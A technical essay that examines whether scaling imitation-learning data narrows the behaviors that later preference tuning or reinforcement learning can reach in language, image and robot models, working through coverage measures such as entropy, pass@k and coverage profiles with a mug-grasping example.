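# Whether scaling imitation data narrows the range of behaviors available for later alignment

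## Imitation training, preference tuning and the argument for narrowing

Large language models, image generators and learned robot controllers usually go through two stages of training. Engineers first train a neural network to imitate many recorded examples, such as web pages, captioned pictures or logs of people steering robot arms. They then adjust the network toward behavior that people prefer or that an automatic checker accepts. Much of the practical work of AI alignment, the effort to make a system act as people intend, takes place in this second stage, so it depends on the range of behaviors still available after the first. One argument is that this range narrows as the amount of imitation data grows.

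For example, suppose a household robot is trained on recordings of people lifting mugs, all by the handle. It learns to lift mugs reliably by the handle. Its owner would rather it lifted them by the rim, perhaps because the handles are cracked, and rates each lift as good or bad. But the robot only ever lifts by the handle, so the owner never has a rim lift to rate as good. Ten times as many handle recordings would not help, and might make things worse by training away the clumsy attempts in which the gripper strayed toward the rim.

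*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a real but easier version of this case. The user wanted a robot arm to pick up a cup by its handle, because a gripper inside the cup would contaminate the water. The training set for each task held 100 demonstrations, chosen to cover several modes. A mode is a distinct way of responding or acting around which a policy's probability is concentrated. This version is easier because feedback may only have to favor a mode the robot already has, whereas the owner of the cracked mugs is asking for one the robot has never seen.

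### Learning by imitation

All of these systems can be treated as policies, which are rules that give each possible output or action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). For a robot, the situation is mostly what its cameras show and the action is a short sequence of motor commands.

Imitation training adjusts the policy so that the recorded examples become as probable as possible. Given $n$ recorded pairs of a situation $x^i$ and a response $y^i$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

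$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y^i \mid x^i).$$

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so for language the sum breaks up into a long series of next-token predictions (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *The Coverage Principle*). Roboticists call the same procedure behavioral cloning. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same formula with motor actions in place of tokens.

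In the simplest setting, with a short list of situations and actions, the best imitator matches how often the demonstrator took each action in each situation. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, write the cloned policy as $T(s,a)/T(s)$, which is the number of times the demonstrator took action $a$ in situation $s$ divided by the number of times that situation came up. This objective does not reward a policy for being narrower than its data. If 90 of 100 recordings use the handle and 10 use the rim, the policy uses the rim a tenth of the time. If no recording uses the rim, the policy gives it probability zero and the robot will never try it.

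Continuous movements raise a problem that counting does not reveal. Gao and colleagues describe demonstrations in which some people grasp a cup by the handle and others by the rim. A network that predicts one best motion may average the two grasps and close the gripper where there is no good grip.

Diffusion models were a way around this, and they are also the standard way to generate images. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical tutorial, compresses the idea to "noise in, data out". In the version that Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, use for a current image generator, training takes a real image $x_0$ and some random noise $\epsilon$ and blends them:

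$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the clean image, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the caption, and learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction backward in small steps, so different starting noise gives a different picture.

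For a robot, the model generates a sequence of actions instead of a picture, guided by the camera view instead of a caption. It can then produce a handle grasp from one noise sample and a rim grasp from another, without averaging the two. Gao and colleagues caution that the training objective does not guarantee that sampling will produce every strategy in the demonstrations.

### What happens after the base model

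The base model is the model as it stands after large-scale imitation. Everything later is post-training, and it comes in a few standard forms.

Supervised fine-tuning continues imitation training on a smaller, better chosen set of examples. These are prompts with good responses for a language model, and further demonstrations for a robot. Robot fine-tuning sometimes uses few demonstrations. Gao and colleagues give a range of 10 to 150 for adapting OpenVLA, an openly available robot model, to new tasks on one type of arm. Because the examples come from outside the model, supervised fine-tuning can add behavior that the base model lacks.

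Preference tuning raises the probability of outputs that people prefer. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict those rankings, and the original model (the policy) is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of outputs, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Xu and colleagues explain that image generators need preference tuning because learning to remove noise does not directly capture what people care about in a picture, such as composition or faithfulness to the prompt.

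Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program, such as a unit test for code or a check for an exact match with a known answer. In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and RLVR teaches judgment. Developers often use several of these methods in sequence. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that went through pretraining, two intermediate stages, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order.

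The argument for narrowing turns on how a reward changes a policy, so one update is worth following in detail. In group relative policy optimization, the method Xu and colleagues build on, the policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt and each output receives a reward $R$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

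Training then makes outputs with a positive $A$ more likely and outputs with a negative $A$ less likely.

Suppose the robot makes eight lifts, one of them by the rim, and the owner gives 1 for a rim lift and 0 for anything else. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the rim lift gets an $A$ of about 2.6 and each handle lift gets about −0.4. These values push the policy strongly toward rim lifts. If all eight lifts use the handle, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every $A$ is 0 and the owner's ratings don't change the policy.

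### The argument in three premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Scaling imitation training narrows the policy: as training grows, probability gathers on fewer modes.
2. Tuning mostly reweights the modes that the base model already has.
3. Tuning cannot teach what the policy never samples.

Therefore scaling imitation data shrinks the range of behaviors that later alignment can reach.

An undated essay, *The Reachability of Steering*, gives a blunt version of the second and third premises for robots. It argues that every method of steering a frozen policy multiplies the base distribution by some non-negative weight. A behavior with zero probability in the base distribution stays at zero, so the width of that distribution limits what steering can produce. Concluding that this limit tightens as the data grow also requires the first premise.

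The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that scaling removes some behaviors people would want. A base model that stops producing gibberish has a narrower range of behaviors, but it has lost nothing useful for alignment.

The first premise would be false if a policy kept or gained modes as imitation training grew. Suppose one demonstrator in ten lifts by the rim. A set of three recordings will include no rim lifts about 73 percent of the time, and a policy cloned from such a set will never lift by the rim. A set of a hundred will miss them less than once in 30,000 tries, so more data widens the policy in this case. Chen and colleagues make a similar point with a biased coin, and argue more generally that next-token prediction pushes a model toward covering its data, including rare good responses. Their argument assumes that the data contain such responses, and the handle recordings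 do not.

Wagenmaker and colleagues are more worried about cloning, but mostly when there are few demonstrations and the policy commits too firmly to the little it has seen. That narrowness comes from too little data, so the first premise also requires either that the data become more uniform as they grow or that something in training makes the policy narrower than the data it copies.

The second premise would be false if tuning regularly built up modes the base model did not have. Whether it does depends largely on where the examples come from. Tian and colleagues apply DPO to pairs of action sequences sampled from the robot's own starting policy, which fits the picture of reweighting well. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, apply closely related methods, with a loss function from the same family, to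 folding clothes. But their preferred examples are 60 new demonstrations of the fold a user wants, given to a policy that had learned a default fold, so the information comes from a person. The second premise is plausible only for tuning on the policy's own outputs, and the fairest reading limits it to that case.

Even for such tuning, the third premise fails if the policy can reach a new behavior gradually. *PrefPI* (2026) studies this problem in robots, for behaviors so unlikely under the initial policy that they may never appear in the first batch of attempts. It proposes repeated rounds of sampling, collecting preferences and shifting the policy, with each round sampling from the policy shifted in the last. The mug owner could favor the highest grip on the handle in each round until some grips land on the rim. This requires a path of intermediate grips, an owner who rewards progress along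 it, and enough variation in each round to find the next step.

A neural network also shares its parameters across situations, so rewarding rim lifts on bowls might make rim lifts on mugs more likely, even though the robot has never tried one on a mug. The table of counts cannot represent this effect.

For language models, *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear whether RLVR brings out new capabilities or only sharpens the distribution over what the model already knows. It also points out that an update based on a limited batch favors the modes that happened to appear in it, so tuning itself can crowd out valid alternatives. A tuned model with few modes is therefore weak evidence for the first premise unless someone has also examined the base model.

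### Three things that "scaling" can mean

The word "scaling" covers at least three changes, and they need not push in the same direction.

One way to scale imitation data is to add more examples of the same kind, such as another ten thousand handle lifts in the same kitchen. The first premise looks strongest here, because each new recording confirms the pattern in the earlier ones.

Another is more varied examples, with new kitchens, new mugs and people with different habits. Here the natural expectation is the reverse, at least if the variety extends to how people act. If everyone in a thousand new kitchens still holds the mug by its handle, the examples add no variety of grip. Gao and colleagues distinguish new conditions from repetition in discussing which demonstrations to collect, and they note that giving some datasets more weight in training cannot make up for behaviors missing from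 all of them.

The third is a larger model trained for longer, which may have two opposite effects, neither of which comes from adding data. Extra capacity may let a network keep apart two strategies that a smaller one would blur together, while many passes over a fixed dataset may teach it to reproduce the recordings too exactly.

Developers tend to change all of these together, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for a difference between two models. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) keeps parameter count fixed by using three base models with 8 billion parameters each, trained on about 15, 15.6 and 36 trillion tokens. But the models come from different developers, so they differ in more than token count.

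### Out of reach, or only expensive

The conclusion could mean that some behaviors become impossible to reach by tuning (the strong reading) or only that they become harder to reach (the weak reading).

Taken literally, the strong reading requires the behavior to have a probability of exactly zero, which puts it outside the policy's support. A table of counts produces such zeros, but the last step of a standard language model's computation gives every possible token some probability, however small. So anyone defending the strong conclusion for language models has to mean that the behavior is so rare that no realistic amount of sampling will find it.

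On the weak reading, the question is how many more samples it takes to find a behavior, and Wagenmaker and colleagues provide a way to measure this. If a policy gives every action at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the probability that the demonstrator gave it, finding one of the demonstrator's actions may take up to $1/\gamma$ times as many samples from the policy as from the demonstrator.

How much this matters depends on how long each sample takes to collect and judge. If a lift takes 30 seconds and one lift in ten uses the rim, the robot needs about five minutes on average to produce a rim lift. At one in a thousand it needs more than eight hours, and at one in a million nearly a year of nonstop lifting. A language model working on problems with an automatic checker can get through a million short attempts far more easily. Human judgment is slower than the robot. Tian and colleagues report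 that 200 preference rankings for a single task took about a day to collect. A behavior that a model solving equations can still find with some extra sampling can therefore be practically out of reach, at the same low probability, for a robot whose owner rates every lift.

The price also has an upper limit, because the owner can stop rating lifts and demonstrate a few by the rim.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) makes a related claim about whether a model keeps a behavior, rather than whether it can reach it or how much training that takes. According to the paper, further training tends to pull a tuned model back toward its pretraining distribution, and the pull grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. A behavior could be easy to reach and still hard to keep, so this claim can be true even if all three premises are false.

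## How the range of a model's behavior is measured

Whether a policy has narrowed depends on the measure, and the usual measures give conflicting results even in very small cases. Suppose a robot can lift a mug by the handle, by the body or by the rim. One policy gives these grips probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and another gives them (0.9, 0, 0.1). Both use the handle 90% of the time and one other grip the rest of the time, but only the second can satisfy an owner who wants the mug lifted by the rim. The table adds two more policies for comparison.

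| Probability of handle, body, rim | Grips in the support | Entropy | Chance of a rim lift within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 2 | 0.33 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3 | 0.11 | 63% |

A policy's support, the set of outputs with probability above zero, is a poor measure of a language model's range because it includes almost any text. Sampling settings can, however, reduce some probabilities to exactly zero. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses a "top-p" of 0.95, a common setting that keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to 95 percent and drops the rest. The same network can therefore have a different support under different settings.

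Effective support, the set of outputs likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples, is more useful. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to questions with checkable answers, and counts a question as accessible if the model's chance of answering correctly exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) ties the threshold to the developer's sampling budget, so effective support depends on that budget and the sampling settings as well as the model.

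### Entropy and counting modes

Entropy measures how unpredictable a single draw from the policy is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which behaviors they belong to, so moving 0.1 from the body to the rim leaves it at 0.33. A policy with higher entropy can even be less likely to produce a particular behavior. In the table, the policy with the highest entropy never lifts by the rim, while the one with the lowest entropy probably will within 100 tries.

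Another problem is that entropy over tokens or sentences mixes differences in meaning with differences in wording. A model that chooses evenly among ten phrasings of the same advice has an entropy of 2.3 nats, while one that chooses evenly between two sentences giving opposite advice has an entropy of only 0.69 nats.

Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, removes the wording. The procedure samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probability in each group $c$ and takes the entropy over groups:

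$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x).$$

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a simpler variant that uses the share of samples in each group instead of the model's probabilities, so it also works when those probabilities are hidden. The ten phrasings now score 0, and the opposite pieces of advice still score 0.69.

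Entropy over tokens and entropy over answers can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues found that in some models tuned by RLVR, token choices became more uncertain on average while final answers became more concentrated. High token entropy may not be a good sign either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found higher token entropy in failed attempts than in successful ones across six training objectives, although it used only one model family and one random seed.

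Another approach is to count modes. *NoveltyBench* (2025) draws $k$ outputs and reports how many different kinds they contain, using a classifier trained on 1,000 human-labeled pairs of outputs to decide which ones differ. Cheng and colleagues count the strategies behind a model's answers to a problem. Analytic reduction and exhaustive search count as two strategies, but a change of notation doesn't count as a new one.

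Counts of the distinct kinds of behavior in a model's samples come closest to the ordinary meaning of "narrowing," but they depend on how researchers define the kinds and how many samples they take. With 16 samples, a kind with probability 0.01 goes unseen about 85 percent of the time. A count also gives a kind that appears once in 16 samples the same weight as one that appears 15 times.

### Sampling until something works

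The last column of the table is an example of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples succeeds. If one sample succeeds with probability $p$, and the samples are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. So

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A behavior with a probability of 1 in 100 per sample has about a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to about 1 percent, and raising it to 63 percent takes 10,000 samples.

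On a benchmark, researchers average pass@k over many problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that solves each problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but with ten attempts the first model reaches 0.999 while the second stays at 0.5. This is why *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a curve from $k=1$ to $k=256$ instead of a single number.

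Even the curve may not show a change in which problems a model solves. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, a model solved 12 questions before RLVR and 12 after, but only 10 were the same.

Since nobody knows $p$, researchers estimate pass@k by drawing $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counting the $c$ correct ones:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The pass@k estimate for a problem is 1 minus the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 samples are correct and $k=5$, that share is 56/252, so the estimate is 0.78. When $k$ equals $n$, the total number of samples, the estimate is 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise, so one lucky success can determine the result. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that rankings of models become unstable as $k$ approaches $n$.

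### Impossible or only rare

No finite number of samples can show that a behavior has probability zero. Cheng and colleagues give a model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. If all of them fail, the success probability could still be as high as 0.29 percent, because a model with that probability would fail 1,024 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, $n$ failures rule out probabilities above roughly $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. Wu and colleagues allow up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. If all of those fail, the success probability could still be as high as about 0.018 percent.

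Whether that remaining possibility matters depends on how often the behavior appears during training. Cheng and colleagues' main training runs drew 16 answers to each of 512 problems at every step for 200 steps. That is about 1.6 million answers spread over roughly 48,000 problems, or only about 34 per problem. A trick that solves one problem and turns up once in 10,000 attempts would probably never appear in training. But a habit that shows up in one answer in 10,000 across all problems would appear about 160 times, even though a test of 1,000 samples would usually miss it. Pass@k on single problems is therefore a poor guide to general habits such as tone or caution, because the model can learn those from any prompt during tuning.

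### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on a set of probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per question, the base model reached a pass@k of 1. Random guessing among those 30 values would get a given question right within 100 tries about 97 percent of the time.

They propose complementing pass@k with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. Writing $G(\tau)$ for that share, they show that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

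$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

At $k=1{,}000$, more than 99 percent of the weight in pass@k falls on success rates below half a percent. Pass@k at large $k$ therefore measures almost entirely rare successes, some of which are guesses.

Cover@τ is useful for judging whether a model's answers are reliable, but less useful for judging what tuning can reach. A real rim lift that happens once in a thousand tries fails any sensible reliability threshold, yet it could still be enough for tuning to build on. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at $k=32$ to limit lucky hits, but this also discards rare, real successes. The better approach here seems to be Qu's proposal to keep $k$ large, check the reasoning in a random subset of the successes and report how many are false.

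The same problem arises even when there are many possible answers. If a human or automatic judge wrongly approves one output in a thousand, a behavior the model never produces will seem to appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 63 percent of the time.

### The coverage profile

None of these measures compares the whole policy with the behavior someone wants. The coverage profile, which Chen and colleagues define in *The Coverage Principle*, makes that comparison. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution the data came from and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. Draw a prompt $x$, then draw a response $y$ from $\pi_D$, and divide the probability $\pi_D$ gives that response by the probability the model gives it. The coverage profile at scale $N$ is the chance that this ratio is at least $N$:

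$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

The name is a little misleading, because the number measures what the model misses, so lower is better. Suppose the demonstrators use the three grips with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the trained policy uses them with probabilities (0.9, 0.099, 0.001). The ratio of the demonstrators' probability to the policy's is 100 for the rim grip and close to 1 for the other two. So $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0.1 for any $N$ from 2 to 100, because a tenth of the demonstrators' lifts use the rim grip, which the policy uses 100 times less often than they do. For $N$ above 100, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is zero.

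Wagenmaker and colleagues' $\gamma$ uses the same kind of ratio but requires every demonstrator action to meet the threshold, whereas the coverage profile allows a small share to fail.

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\left[\log\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Imitation training lowers this number when it improves the fit to the data distribution. The coverage profile describes the upper tail of the quantity that KL averages, so a low KL limits how bad coverage can be. For $N$ above $e$ (about 2.72),

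$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\log(N/e)}.$$

To prove this, let $X$ be the ratio. The quantity $\log X - 1 + 1/X$ is never negative, and its average under $\pi_D$ is at most the KL divergence. Wherever $X \ge N$, the quantity is at least $\log N - 1 = \log(N/e)$. So the share of responses with $X \ge N$, multiplied by $\log(N/e)$, is at most the KL divergence.

In the mug example, the KL divergence is about 0.367, so the bound at $N=100$ is 0.102, close to the true value of 0.1. Chen and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight in the worst case, but it can also be very loose. If a demonstrator lifts by the rim once in a thousand tries and the clone never does, the KL divergence is infinite, but $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is only 0.001.

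The KL bound is even looser for long responses, because the KL divergence of a whole text adds up over its tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 from the KL bound alone would then take on the order of $e^{100}$ samples.

The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* avoids this growth. For the model that maximizes the likelihood of $n$ training examples, it has roughly the form

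$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{\log N}+C_{\text{coarse}}.$$

Both terms grow with the variety of models that training could have produced, and shrink as $n$ grows. $C_{\text{fine}}$ counts models that differ only slightly, while $C_{\text{coarse}}$ counts only models that differ greatly and allows for responses too rare to have appeared in the data. Neither term depends explicitly on response length.

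Underweighting a training example by a factor of $N$ relative to the true distribution lowers a model's log-likelihood by $\log N$. A model that does this on many examples will have a lower likelihood than one that fits them better, so it cannot be the maximizer. This counts against the general claim that scaling imitation data narrows a model's range of behaviors, since more data from the same varied source should improve coverage of that source.

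### Why coverage matters for sampling

Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. When every reward is 0 or 1, the average reward of the returned response equals pass@$N$.

If the model gives a desired response at least $1/M$ of the probability that a target policy gives it, then a modest multiple of $M$ samples should be enough to match the target. Chen and colleagues give a precise bound for any target policy $\pi_T$. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi_T\,\|\,\hat\pi)$ is at most one half and $N$ is at least $2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the average reward of Best-of-$N$ falls short of the target's by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$. For $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 920 samples are enough.

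They also prove a converse, that for any model and any target, there is a reward on which Best-of-$N$ falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. In the proof, they reward exactly the responses that the model underweights by a factor of $2N$ or more. This is a worst case, and Best-of-$N$ may do better on a user's actual reward.

Reinforcement learning is harder to analyze than best-of-$N$ because a policy in training samples from itself, rather than always from the base model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the base model's coverage may be lost during training. Chen and colleagues also say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unclear.

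### A better fit with worse coverage

The theorem describes the end point of ideal training. In an experiment on graph search, Chen and colleagues showed that coverage can get worse during training while the KL divergence keeps improving.

In one experiment, a small transformer received a list of connections between numbered nodes and had to find a path from a start to a goal. Each graph had eight layers between the start and the goal, and two of them offered a choice between an even and an odd node, so four paths were valid. In 90 percent of the graphs, the demonstrated path followed a rule that set which node to take based on whether the layer's number was even or odd. In the other 10 percent, it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to distinguish the two kinds of graph, but doing so required a calculation too hard for the model to learn at this stage.

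The model was first pretrained on a broader mixture, then fine-tuned for 50,000 steps on two kinds of graph, one common and one rare. KL divergence fell throughout, but coverage was best partway through and then got worse, as the model improved on the common graphs at the expense of the rare ones.

A simplified version with one choice shows how this happens. Suppose the model cannot tell the two kinds of graph apart. If it follows each rule half the time, its KL divergence is 0.69. If it follows the common rule 90 percent of the time, the divergence falls to 0.33 and pass@1 rises from 50 to 82 percent. But on the rare graphs the right path now has a probability of only 0.1, so $\mathrm{Cov}_4$ rises from 0 to 0.1 and pass@8 falls from 99.6 to about 96 percent.

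This result supports the first premise, and it didn't come from repeating a small dataset, since fine-tuning used fresh examples at every step. But the support is limited. In the simplified version, the policy ends up no narrower than its data and still takes the rare path one time in ten. The real experiment used a tiny model on a task built to produce the conflict.

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, found a similar trade-off in OLMo-3 7B, a full-sized language model. Four of the paper's five authors also worked on *The Coverage Principle*, so this is not independent confirmation. The researchers changed supervised fine-tuning to skip the examples on which the model had already improved most. On one set of coding problems, pass@1 fell from 53.0 to 51.4 percent while pass@16 rose from 74.7 to 78.8 percent. Scores did not improve on one of the math benchmarks. After reinforcement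 learning, models given the modified fine-tuning scored up to 3.9 percentage points higher on pass@1.

### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and often keep the one that best predicts held-out data. In the graph experiment, this method selects a late checkpoint with worse coverage. Developers can't choose directly by coverage because they don't know $\pi_D$.

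Chen and colleagues get around this with a tournament. For each pair of checkpoints, they count the share of held-out examples to which the rival $\pi'$ gives at least $N$ times the probability that $\pi$ does. If $S_N(\pi',\pi)$ is that share, each checkpoint's score is its worst result against any rival, and the lowest score wins:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi'} S_N(\pi',\pi).$$

In the one-choice example with $N=4$, the even-handed checkpoint gives the rare paths five times the probability that the later checkpoint does, so the later checkpoint loses on 10 percent of the examples. The later checkpoint gives the common paths only 1.8 times the probability that the even-handed one does, so the even-handed checkpoint loses on none and wins the tournament.

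Chen and colleagues prove that the winner's coverage is nearly as good as the best candidate's, though it requires more samples. In the graph experiment, the checkpoints selected by tournament had better pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

Robots need another method, because measuring pass@k requires returning the robot to the same starting position for every attempt. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) sample several movements from the model for each held-out camera view and measure how far each is from what the demonstrator did. Scoring a checkpoint only by its closest sample favors checkpoints from too early in training, which are still clumsy but occasionally right. Their criterion therefore uses the spread of errors to balance the best samples against the typical ones.

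### What the coverage theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the class of models contains the true data distribution and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. Real training only approximates this. For a simplified class of language models, Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can worsen as responses get longer under plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic step-by-step training method, and that rescaling the steps removes the problem. They also assume that prompts come from the same distribution before and after post-training.

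The profile also compares exact responses, so it can make a model look worse than it is when many different responses would be acceptable. For example, a model may score badly because it words good advice differently from the data. The paper suggests a version for reasoning tasks that compares only final answers.

The assumption that matters most for the narrowing argument is that the training data already cover the wanted task. If a tenth of the data's responses to a prompt are correct, good coverage of the data carries over to the correct responses, with the error multiplied by about ten. In general, for any $K$ and $M$ of at least 2,

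$$\mathrm{Cov}_{KM}(\pi_T\,\|\,\hat\pi)\le M\,\mathrm{Cov}_{K}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)+\mathrm{Cov}_{M}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_D).$$

The last term measures how poorly the data cover the target. If the owner wants rim lifts and every recording shows a handle lift, that term is 1 however large $M$ is. Even if perfect imitation reduces the other term to zero, the inequality guarantees nothing about rim lifts.

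## Whether more data narrows language and image models

The first premise is that models concentrate probability on fewer modes as imitation training grows. For language and image models, whether this happens depends mostly on what the added data contain. The training objective penalizes a model heavily for missing something in its data and only lightly for adding something that isn't there.

Suppose people lift a mug by the handle nine times in ten and by the body one time in ten. A policy that matches these proportions has the lowest possible average loss. If it lifts by the body only once in a thousand times, its average loss rises by 0.37 nats. At once in a million, the rise is 1.06 nats. If it never lifts by the body, the loss is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But if a policy uses grips nobody recorded for a tenth of its lifts and splits the rest nine to one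 between handle and body, its average loss is only 0.11 nats above the minimum.

### Variety in the data and ignorance about it

A policy's behavior can vary because the people it imitates differ from one another, or because it has too few examples to show what they do. More data from the same source removes the variation caused by too few examples but keeps the variation among people.

Suppose there are ten possible grips. People use the handle 90 percent of the time, the body 10 percent, and never the rim or any of the other seven. A policy with a uniform prior treats all ten as equally likely until the data show otherwise. In the simplest version, it behaves as if it had seen each grip once before training began. After $n$ recordings, $c$ of which show a particular grip, it gives that grip a probability of

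$$\frac{c+1}{n+10}.$$

If the recordings split exactly 90 to 10, the policy develops like this:

| Recordings | Handle | Body | Rim (never recorded) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1/20 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 1/110 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.10 | about 1/1,000 | 0.39 |

Too little data can leave out the body grip. A set of ten recordings has a 35 percent chance of not including it, while a set of a hundred almost always includes it. Beyond that, its share stays near 10 percent as recordings are added. The rim grip only becomes rarer with more recordings, so an owner hoping to reward a rim lift would wait about 50 times as long with the last policy in the table as with the first.

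So the first premise holds only for behaviors that the data lack. Entropy does not show whether a policy has lost those behaviors or ones that the data contain. Here it falls from 1.78 to 0.39, close to the data's 0.33. A researcher who measured only entropy would report severe narrowing, although the policy still uses every grip that people used.

An imitation model also becomes useful in large part by losing the variation that comes from ignorance. If a language model has a 1 percent chance of producing a stray token at each step, almost every 1,000-token answer will contain one. If the chance is 0.01 percent, about nine in ten answers will contain none. A few of the lost answers might have been what somebody wanted, but most would have been useless.

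The uniform prior is a crude model of a neural network because a network generalizes from one situation to another. A language model trained on sonnets and on tax advice can write tax advice as a sonnet, and more data of both kinds probably makes it better at this even if no example combines them. The table therefore overstates the loss for behaviors that a model can produce by combining recorded ones.

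### Approaching the data from either side

A policy that simply counts has the opposite problem from one with a uniform prior. Cloned from a single recording, it repeats that recording forever. The difference shows up in the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from a policy match:

$$C(p)=\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The measure of repetition is 0.82 for the people in the example. For the counting policy, it averages $0.82+0.18/n$ after $n$ recordings, which is 1 after one recording and 0.838 after ten. For the policy with the uniform prior, it is about 0.28 after ten recordings and 0.81 after a thousand. The counting policy starts too repetitive and the uniform-prior policy starts too varied, but both approach the variety of the data as recordings are added.

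Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, derive a formula that covers both cases. Let $p$ be the true probabilities in some context, $\hat q$ the probabilities of a model trained on a random sample, and $b$ the model's average error over many such samples. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat q)]-C(p)=\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat q)+\|b\|^2+2\,p\cdot b.$$

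The first term measures how much the trained model changes from one sample to the next, and the second is the size of its average error. Neither can be negative, so they can only increase repetition. The third term can have either sign, and is negative when the model gives too little probability to the most common outputs, as a model does when it starts out nearly uniform. For the uniform-prior policy after ten recordings, the third term is −0.72, which far outweighs the other two.

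To check this on neural networks, the researchers invented a language whose true probabilities they knew and trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 dataset sizes. Starting from random weights, the models with the least data were more varied than the language. At most of the larger sizes, the models were somewhat less varied than the language, and additional data moved them toward its true level.

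They also prove that a good fit limits how repetitive a model can be:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

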